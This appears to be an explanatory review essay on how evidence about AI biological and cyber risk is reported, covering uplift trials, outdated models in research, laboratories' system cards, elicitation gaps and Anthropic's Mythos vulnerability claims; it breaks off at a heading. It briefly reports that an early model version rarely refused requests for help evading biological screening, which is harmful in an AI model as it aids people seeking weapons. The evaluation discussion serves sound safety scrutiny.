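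Smaller trials can show even less. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States reported a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It compared using an AI reasoning model with having internet access alone. In a trial of that size, even if four of five people succeeded with AI and only one of five without it, the one-sided *P* value would be about 0.10. Such a pilot can help researchers plan a larger trial, but a finding of no significant difference is almost no evidence about safety.

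### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Even people who accepted that the trial showed little uplift disagreed about the reason. Some thought it confirmed how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, and others that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to find out in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by examining the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

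They looked first at molecular cloning, the one task at which the AI group did slightly worse. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and pick a suitable method before doing the work by hand. A model should be able to help with those choices, which require no manual skill. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as though 44 people had known what to do but failed at the manual work.

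According to the notebooks, many participants requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 33 of the 60 used the right pieces, and four of those chose a method that couldn't work. So 29 people, not 56, could have succeeded at the practical step. Twelve did, which raises the apparent success rate at that step from 21% to as much as 41%.

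The low success rate therefore partly reflects mistakes made before the practical work began, often after bad advice from a model, and not only a lack of practical skill. Anyone who cited the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects us should now be less confident, because bad advice is easier to fix than a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

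It isn't evidence of uplift, though, because uplift is a difference between groups and all of these figures come from the AI group. Recoding why people failed doesn't change the success rates, which were still 16% with AI and 18% without it. The 29 also weren't a random sample of the group. They had already got the earlier choices right, so they may have been more careful or able than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues accepted that nobody can tell whether the rest would have failed at the practical step anyway.

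The reanalysis helps show what better advice might achieve. If all 60 had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%, well above the internet group's 18%. This estimate assumes that the weaker participants would have done as well as the stronger ones, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that future trials with more advanced models "could find greater uplift", and their evidence supports that tentative claim.

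## Old models reported as "AI"

Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their laboratory trial, which makes it harder to misreport as a finding about AI in general. That mistake is much easier to make with most research on language models, because researchers test one or two models, which may already be old or may be the cheap version, and then draw conclusions about what "AI" or "LLMs" can do. The finding can be true of the models they tested but false of the best models available when somebody reads it.

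This usually understates what AI can do, because newer models tend to do better at the same tasks. It usually understates the risk too, since a more capable model can give more help to someone planning harm. (Stronger safeguards can offset this, and so can obstacles that have nothing to do with knowledge.)

### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure the problem in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, and found 112,303 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a language model to sort these papers and kept 18,574 in which researchers had tested a named model on a task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education.

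Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model available at the time of the tests. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it.

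The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the gap of 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year because the models researchers used were improving only about two thirds as fast as the best ones. In the first quarter of 2026, the main model in these papers was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

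The 10.45 figure depends heavily on assumed testing dates. Gringras and Salahshoor found test dates in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could check. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If the tests took place earlier than that, the best model available at the time would have been weaker and the gap smaller.

| Assumed date of the tests, where the paper gives none | Median gap in points |
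|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication (main estimate) | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| No assumption: only the 746 papers that give a date | 3.52 |

The last figure requires no guess and is only a third of the main estimate. Researchers who record the date may also take more care over which model they test. Or most researchers may test about a year before they publish, in which case 10.45 is too high. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right. The top row is the most relevant for someone reading a paper the day it comes out, because it roughly compares the tested model with what is available that day.

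Testing an old model does little harm if readers know that it's old. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the share has been rising. Some of these conclusions may be justified, because the audit counts a general claim the same way whether it's based on many leading models or a single weak one.

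Tests can fall short in ways other than the model's age. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. In about two thirds of these cases, they tested GPT-3.5 when they could have used GPT-4. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, but only 21.2% of the full texts about such models disclosed whether researchers had switched this on. Small shortcomings can also compound. If nine separate shortcomings each reduced a model's performance by 10%, it would keep 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its performance. This is only an illustration, since real shortcomings overlap and can partly offset one another.

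The audit did not cover research on biological weapons or persuasion, so its percentages may not apply there. It also didn't rerun any tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," because a newer model might fail at the same task. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tended to use models that were further behind, as one might expect if outdated models were the main reason papers found that AI fails. The difference was −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20. This null result is fairly informative because the interval excludes any large difference in the expected direction. It still doesn't show what retesting would find, since the papers covered very different tasks.

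### Two more sentences in the methods

As a remedy, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journal editors to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the claim is about the best models, the ones in everyday use or one particular tier, with a tested model to match
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one

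They estimate that this would take about two sentences. The other ten items include tools, prompts, the number of runs and the date of the tests.

The checklist oddly doesn't require the date, even though missing dates caused so much trouble in the audit. A separate specification of the same checklist does require it, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two. Requiring the exact model version partly makes up for the omission, since a reader can look up when that model came out. But few readers of a policy document will do that, and the date is the only item on the list that all of them would understand immediately.

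### A review from December 2024

The audit did not trace any single finding through later citations. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Peppin and colleagues posted in December 2024, is a good paper to trace this way. It reviews the public evidence for two worries: that chatbots help attackers find information and plan, and that specialised biological design tools help attackers create something new.

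Peppin and colleagues tabulated four studies of chatbots: the classroom exercise at MIT, the null results from RAND and OpenAI, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3, which mentioned "minor uplift" with too little detail to judge it. They concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence", which was mostly fair as a description of the published trials. They went too far when they wrote that the evidence suggested current models did not meaningfully increase the risk, because the trials with null results were too small to show that.

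The word "current" was also questionable from the start. The newest named model in the four studies was Claude 3, from March 2024. OpenAI had tested GPT-4, from 2023, and RAND hadn't named its models, so readers can't tell how old they were. By December 2024, OpenAI had released o1, which reasons before it answers, but none of the four studies had tested it. Elsewhere in the paper, Peppin and colleagues reported OpenAI's view that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though OpenAI still rated the risk as limited.

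Peppin and colleagues wrote that their findings did not offer conclusions about future models, and that dismissing the possibility of AI adding to biological risk "would be irresponsible".

The conference version that Peppin and colleagues published in June 2025 has the same table of four studies and the same conclusion about "current" models, although the current models had changed by then. They did add newer material, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. The new material included no uplift trials, so they could reasonably keep their conclusion about such trials.

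The laboratories' own assessments had also changed. According to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a 2026 online essay, OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that its models were approaching its "high" risk level. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold in trials on acquiring biological weapons. Anyone who cited the review after that as a description of current AI left out this contrary evidence.

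### What later documents made of it

Even when a citation gives a date for a finding, the date can be wrong. Peppin and colleagues supported their conclusion with a statement by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. They dated the statement, which opened with the words "At this time", to January 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (August 2025) attributes much the same view to the commission "as of late 2024", most of a year later, and cites the commission, RAND, and Peppin and colleagues together. The most likely explanation is that the paper used the date of the newest of the three references for all of them.

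*The AI Risk Spectrum* also gives an example of how quickly a picture of AI goes out of date. A group of 46 biology and biosecurity experts predicted that AI would not match top teams of virologists at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later testing found that it already had. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert in this group put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models had several abilities, including this skill at troubleshooting.

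*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, a May 2026 paper about how European law should treat a protein-design model, cites Peppin and colleagues for the view that "contemporary biological tools" are highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk. The evidence for this view dates from 2024 or earlier. The paper cites the conference version, dated 2025, which makes the evidence look more recent.

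The reasoning has changed too. Peppin and colleagues had argued that the danger was limited for now because the tools still did badly at some core tasks and took technical expertise to use well. They had not called the tools highly capable. By May 2026, the argument about expertise was weaker, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described AI agents that could operate biological tools and laboratory equipment for a user who gives instructions in ordinary language. The number of tools was also growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107, with nearly as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The paper on ESM3 also cites Brent and McKelvey for the opposite view, so its readers at least learn that the question is disputed.

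The problem is easy to avoid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports, in nearly the same words as Peppin and colleagues, that the literature did not support the idea that public chatbots significantly increase biological risk. But it adds "at the time" and cites a later source that found recent models could give motivated people significant guidance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise follows the null results of 2024 with newer evidence.

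A finding can also be current when someone cites it and still be the wrong basis for a lasting decision. In April 2024, a think tank used the early null results to warn against premature regulation, in ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024). It kept the words "current generation" when it quoted RAND, and the results were only about three months old, so the citation was faithful. But a law passed in 2024 would also have applied to the models of 2025 and 2026, and tests of the current generation couldn't show whether those would need regulating. (They couldn't show that regulation was needed either.)

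### Newer is not a measurement

Even if a 2024 result is out of date, the claim that today's models are far more dangerous has no direct evidence unless someone has tested them. *how to solve ai biosecurity* comes close to making this claim when it says OpenAI had "reversed its own assessment" by April 2025. OpenAI was assessing newer models, so the two assessments could both be right, and "approaching" a level of risk is partly a forecast. Anthropic's 2.53 was a ratio of people's performance on a set of tasks, not of the risk of an attack.

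Newer models know more biology, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the effect on real risk as substantially uncertain. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found "still significant debate" about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the gravest warnings rest on "limited evidence".

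A general capability index can't settle this. The Epoch index covers coding, mathematics, writing, general knowledge and work as an agent, and Epoch warns that specialised models can score low but be very capable in their own field. Nobody knows how many more points a model would need to score before a novice who fails in the laboratory could succeed with its help.

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested models that are now old, as the models behind the 2024 results were when Peppin and colleagues reviewed them. If the best models have kept gaining 12.5 points a year since the summer of 2025, they are now about 18 points ahead of the ones in the trial, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That is a strong reason to doubt that the null result applies to today's models, and to run the trial again. How much more the newer models would help depends on whether novices fail mainly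 because they get bad advice or because they lack hands-on skill.

Officials can't always wait for a new trial, and they can reasonably plan for models that help more than the 2025 ones did, as long as they present this as an expectation. A faithful statement for late 2026 might read: "In a 2025 trial, novices using the leading AI models of the time were not significantly more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices using only the internet. Models have since improved on related written tests, but the trial doesn't show how much the newer ones would help."

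## Safety conclusions in laboratories' own reports

The companies that build the leading models evaluate each new one before release, so they don't have to rely on results from older models. They see every result and publish their conclusions in a system card. Some cards contain many results and a firm conclusion, but no argument connecting them.

Most of these conclusions concern a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a similar threshold, the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear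 weapons.

To judge from test scores whether a model has crossed either threshold, a company has to choose relevant tests, draw out the model's best performance, compare it with a meaningful baseline, and decide which results would count as crossing. Outsiders can check the conclusion only if the company reports all of these steps, and companies most often omit the last one.

Laboratories may have no precise rule to publish on how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing severe risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable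 condition. These scores describe written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

### How OpenAI reached one decision

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's biology tests included these:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | No higher than earlier models, but above the human average | Human average 40% |
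| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Highest of the models tested, but below the experts | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |
| Questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above most experts, below their consensus | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |
| Ten hard questions that need a literature search | 4 correct | OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Seven experts using the model for three to five hours each | Average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 | None |

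The seven experts thought the model could save trained people a lot of time, but they found that it gave incorrect details, which could set semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

These results could support either conclusion. All the models OpenAI tested on the virology questions beat the human average, including GPT-4o from May 2024, so beating that average evidently wasn't enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI treated the agent as High, explaining that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and that several small improvements can together take a model across the threshold. That's a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't show which improvement mattered or how many more OpenAI would have tolerated.

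Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses companies' safety claims on the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that the agent had performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. So OpenAI's conclusion changed much more than its scores did. OpenAI also changed the basis of its safety claim, saying for the first time that a model was safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities.

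### Strong results, then a finding of safety

A month earlier, Stein-Perlman had made a broader complaint in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. According to the post, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but usually didn't explain why the results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

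In the OpenAI example, the company reported four biology tests of o3. It said one was "reaching saturation", meaning that scores were close to the highest the test could usefully measure. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. OpenAI still placed the model just below its threshold, without saying how it had reached that judgement or what results would have changed it.

OpenAI could have argued for its conclusion, for instance by naming the obstacle it thought o3 would not help a novice overcome. A later correction helps its case a little. On the faulty protocols, OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 with web access, just above the median expert's 42%. In the ChatGPT agent card, it reported a lower figure for o3, below the median expert, after doing more to exclude answers the model might have found online. Stein-Perlman couldn't have known about the correction, and OpenAI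 still needed to explain the other results.

The Anthropic example was Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 alongside the larger Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the model "remained below the thresholds of concern", but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant or which tests determined that conclusion. It also stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this shows only that Sonnet 4 was the less dangerous of the two.

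When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. But it later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the LAB-Bench threshold, without mentioning that it had set the test aside.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were getting less out of their models than a determined user could. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned, however, that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

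Scores also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. A model that solves a task in 15% of independent attempts, for instance, has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is fairer when an attacker can easily tell which one worked, but it is a poor measure when each failure takes months in a laboratory.

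In the most extreme case, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think Meta's model was dangerous, and objected only that the tests hadn't supported Meta's reassuring conclusion, which was probably true.

Stein-Perlman described the elicitation examples as "cherry-picked", so they can't show how common weak elicitation is. The complaint about missing arguments is easier to check, because anyone can look for the argument in the card.

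### Three reports against one checklist

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, made a more systematic comparison. They used STREAM, a reporting standard that all three had helped to write. It asks a company to explain six things about its chemical and biological benchmarks:

- why the test is relevant to a threat, with a sample question and the results that would rule the ability in or out
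- how the test was built and graded
- which model version the company tested, with which safeguards and how much elicitation
- how the model scored, with a measure of uncertainty
- how people or some other comparison scored
- what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind and how long it had to interpret the results

STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed and colleagues applied the criteria to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three reviewers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

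Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partially by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Claude 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partially, for any test. Most notably, the reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion.

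Such omissions can change what a reader learns. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though one comparison isn't quite fair because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on virology questions with a single correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the stricter format it recommends for its Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the scores.

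Reed and colleagues also considered why companies might leave information out. A sample question could reveal something dangerous or end up in a future model's training data. Elicitation methods might help attackers or competitors. A company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may find it hard to say in advance exactly what would change its mind. They suggested redacting the sample question, having an independent party verify the elicitation, and publishing an indicative set of results that would signal more risk, without promising to be bound by it. These requests are modest, and the last would address most of Stein-Perlman's complaint.

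The two critiques cover the same companies and largely the same documents, so their agreement is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were already among the most detailed. STREAM doesn't cover red-team exercises or trials with human participants, on which companies partly base their decisions. A company could also meet every STREAM criterion while reporting on a bad test.

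*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed that evaluation reports also describe the people who did the evaluating. Its template covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The paper scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each point. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than good practice, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

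### "Cannot rule out"

A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold may add the safeguards anyway. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so their presence doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

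Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and had "not yet determined" whether the model's abilities required it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In July, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Anthropic was saying that it hadn't shown its model to be below the threshold, while OpenAI was saying that it hadn't shown its model to be above it, so both statements leave open whether the models crossed it.

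Some of the coverage ignored the difference between treating a model as High and finding that it is High. Fortune's headline for Nolan (2025) stated that OpenAI was warning that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". The article opened with a more careful "just maybe" and quoted two OpenAI researchers on the lack of definitive evidence. But it also stated that the High classification "means" the model can give novices meaningful assistance. That matches OpenAI's definition of High, but OpenAI had only decided to treat the model as High.

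IBTimes UK's headline, *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*, presented a capability label as a risk label. OpenAI's label describes what the model could do without safeguards, while the risk to the public also depends on how well the safeguards work. The headline of Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) said that the model "triggers" a new safety level, which suggests that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, but the article's second paragraph reported that Anthropic could not "clearly rule out" the danger.

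Coverage can also make the opposite mistake. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* said that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed the company's threshold", but Anthropic had not determined whether it had. The article mostly corrected this by adding that Anthropic couldn't rule the possibility out. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave a brief and nearly exact account, saying that OpenAI had classified the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk".

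Company staff sometimes spoke more strongly than the reports. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on social media that "the risk is very real", though he added that he couldn't be certain the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also expressed uncertainty, saying that people could try to synthesise something like COVID and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

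That remark comes from *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, which criticized a more reassuring part of the announcement, where Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy didn't publicly define it. The system card described threats relevant to ASL-4, so the claim had some content, but readers couldn't check it against a definition in the policy.

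### The company's own trial

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models covers about ten kinds of biology test, including one with a comparison group. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial at the six other companies it examined, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. (OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was by then a year and a half old.)

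Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold improvement for Opus 4 from this kind of trial. The figure is a ratio of scores for written plans, and it is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Suppose each group had ten people, the internet-only group averaged 25 points out of 100, and individual scores in both groups typically varied by about 20 points around the average. The 95% interval around 2.53 would run from roughly 1.4 to 4.5. A trial of this size can show that a large gain is probably real, but not whether the gain is modest or very large.

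Stein-Perlman called the threshold Anthropic had set for this trial "absurd". Any threshold set as a ratio has a problem, because the highest ratio a model can reach depends on how well people do without it. Perfect plans give a ratio of 4 if the internet-only group averages 25%, but only 2 if it averages 50%. If the comparison group does well enough, a company could set a threshold that no model could reach.

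As its models improved, Anthropic began testing for more advanced abilities. In a later system card, Anthropic lists an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial" and red-teaming by experts. By November 2026, it was giving Claude Mythos 5.2 to teams of specialists, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the card at length. The teams worked on two stand-in problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other involving rare-earth elements.

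Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the virus scenario, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. These are opinions about what would have happened. Nobody reported a comparison group that attempted the task without the model, and people often misjudge how much a tool helped them.

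No report produced with any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate how novel an idea was and to cite research that was only superficially relevant. Quoting the 15-day figure without the feasibility scores gives the impression that the model saves experts weeks on a workable plan, when so far it has saved them time on plans that graders thought mostly wouldn't work.

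### The newest system cards

System cards now make stronger claims about danger than they did in 2025. OpenAI repeated its sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word for GPT-5, and in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) it was still "treating" the models as High in biology. In June 2026, Anthropic likewise said that it treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help make known weapons, a threshold it now calls CB-1. But by September, Anthropic wrote that it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have this ability, so that a person with only basic technical training could get real help from it in making a known weapon. A headline reporting that Anthropic considers its model able to help a novice make a weapon is therefore faithful for Mythos 5.1, though it would have been an overstatement for Opus 4.

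The uncertainty is now about the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and held its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In February, it had similarly said of a threshold for automating AI research that ruling out danger required assessments "more subjective than we would like". These caveats are prominent and useful, but they don't include what would have changed the decision.

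Among outside reviewers, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold for novel weapons, but wrote that readers "need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence behind it. The tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

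The review also questioned the elicitation on one automated test, a biological design task. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources. Their own figures, $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist and $50 for the tokens, give a ratio of about 6 to 15, though this leaves out the specialised processor the model had for its calculations. Either way, the model might well have done better with a larger budget.

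Laboratories' reports have improved in some ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from models pursuing unintended goals is low by setting out eight numbered claims, with supporting arguments and a section on limitations. Critics can challenge a particular claim, which is hard to do when a report gives only its conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biology tests into those used to assess the High threshold, those used for the more serious Critical threshold and those included only for information. Turner quotes OpenAI as calling several of them "exploratory", including one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. Readers can now see which tests OpenAI counted towards each decision, information that was among the things Stein-Perlman had found missing from Anthropic's 2025 card.

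The companies also differ in how much outside checking they report. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had given outsiders early access to assess other risks. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before release, and received preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio found that an early version, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request in that test.

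## Cyber claims made before outsiders could check them

A company that finds a serious flaw in widely used software can't responsibly publish the details until the developers have fixed it, because attackers could use them. It can still announce how many flaws it has found, but the public then has to decide how far to trust the number without seeing what the company counted. Readers faced this problem on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Enough evidence has since come out to check that announcement part by part.

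Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave it to more than 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of this programme, Anthropic made its main claim twice. It first wrote that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and browser. It later wrote that it had used the model to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the developers don't yet know about) "in every major operating system and every major web browser", and that many were critical. The first wording means thousands in total, with at least one in each system, but a hurried reader could take the second to mean thousands in each.

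Anthropic's security researchers explained the basis for the claim the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described giving the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file. Another copy then read the bug reports and filtered out bugs that weren't real or didn't matter much. Anthropic sent the most severe of the remaining bugs to security contractors, who checked them before anyone told the developers.

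The contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then. They matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues said they couldn't be certain how severe the other bugs were, but that "if these results hold consistently", Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. They also called the whole collection "potential vulnerabilities" and said that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them.

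Anthropic left the "if" and the "potential" out of the announcement, though both caveats are in another document it published the same day. IAPS, a policy institute, repeated the figure in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* but at least attributed it, with the words "Anthropic reports that".

### What 198 reports can support

A sample of 198 is large enough for this purpose if it was random. An agreement rate of 89% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 93%, and that range would be almost the same for 2,000 unreviewed reports as for 20,000.

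Carlini and colleagues gave the figure without explaining how the 198 had been chosen. Their account of the process suggests that the contractors saw the worst bugs first. That's the right order for protecting people, but it makes the sample a poor guide to the remaining bugs. Many of the bugs were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, and a standard tool can confirm those almost perfectly. The researchers acknowledged that they had no such tool for logic bugs, in which a program does what its code says but not what its designers meant. If the 198 were mostly memory errors and the rest included many logic bugs, 89% would be too high for the rest. The contractors would also be more likely to agree with the model if they saw its rating before giving their own.

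How much this matters depends on how precise the claim is. Suppose the model had rated 5,000 unreviewed bugs as high or critical. If 89% of those ratings were correct, there would be 4,450 serious vulnerabilities, and if only half were, there would be 2,500. Both numbers fit the announcement's "thousands", so that wording was fairly safe, but a claim that 89% of all the findings were correctly rated would not have been.

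A severity rating also doesn't measure what an attacker could do with a bug. One of the three examples in the announcement was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues added that the flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. Another example was a set of Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. According to the post, the model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans.

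The post is careful about cost, too. The run that found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warned that the smaller figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. (The thousand runs also turned up several dozen other findings.)

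### Publishing a hash in place of a bug

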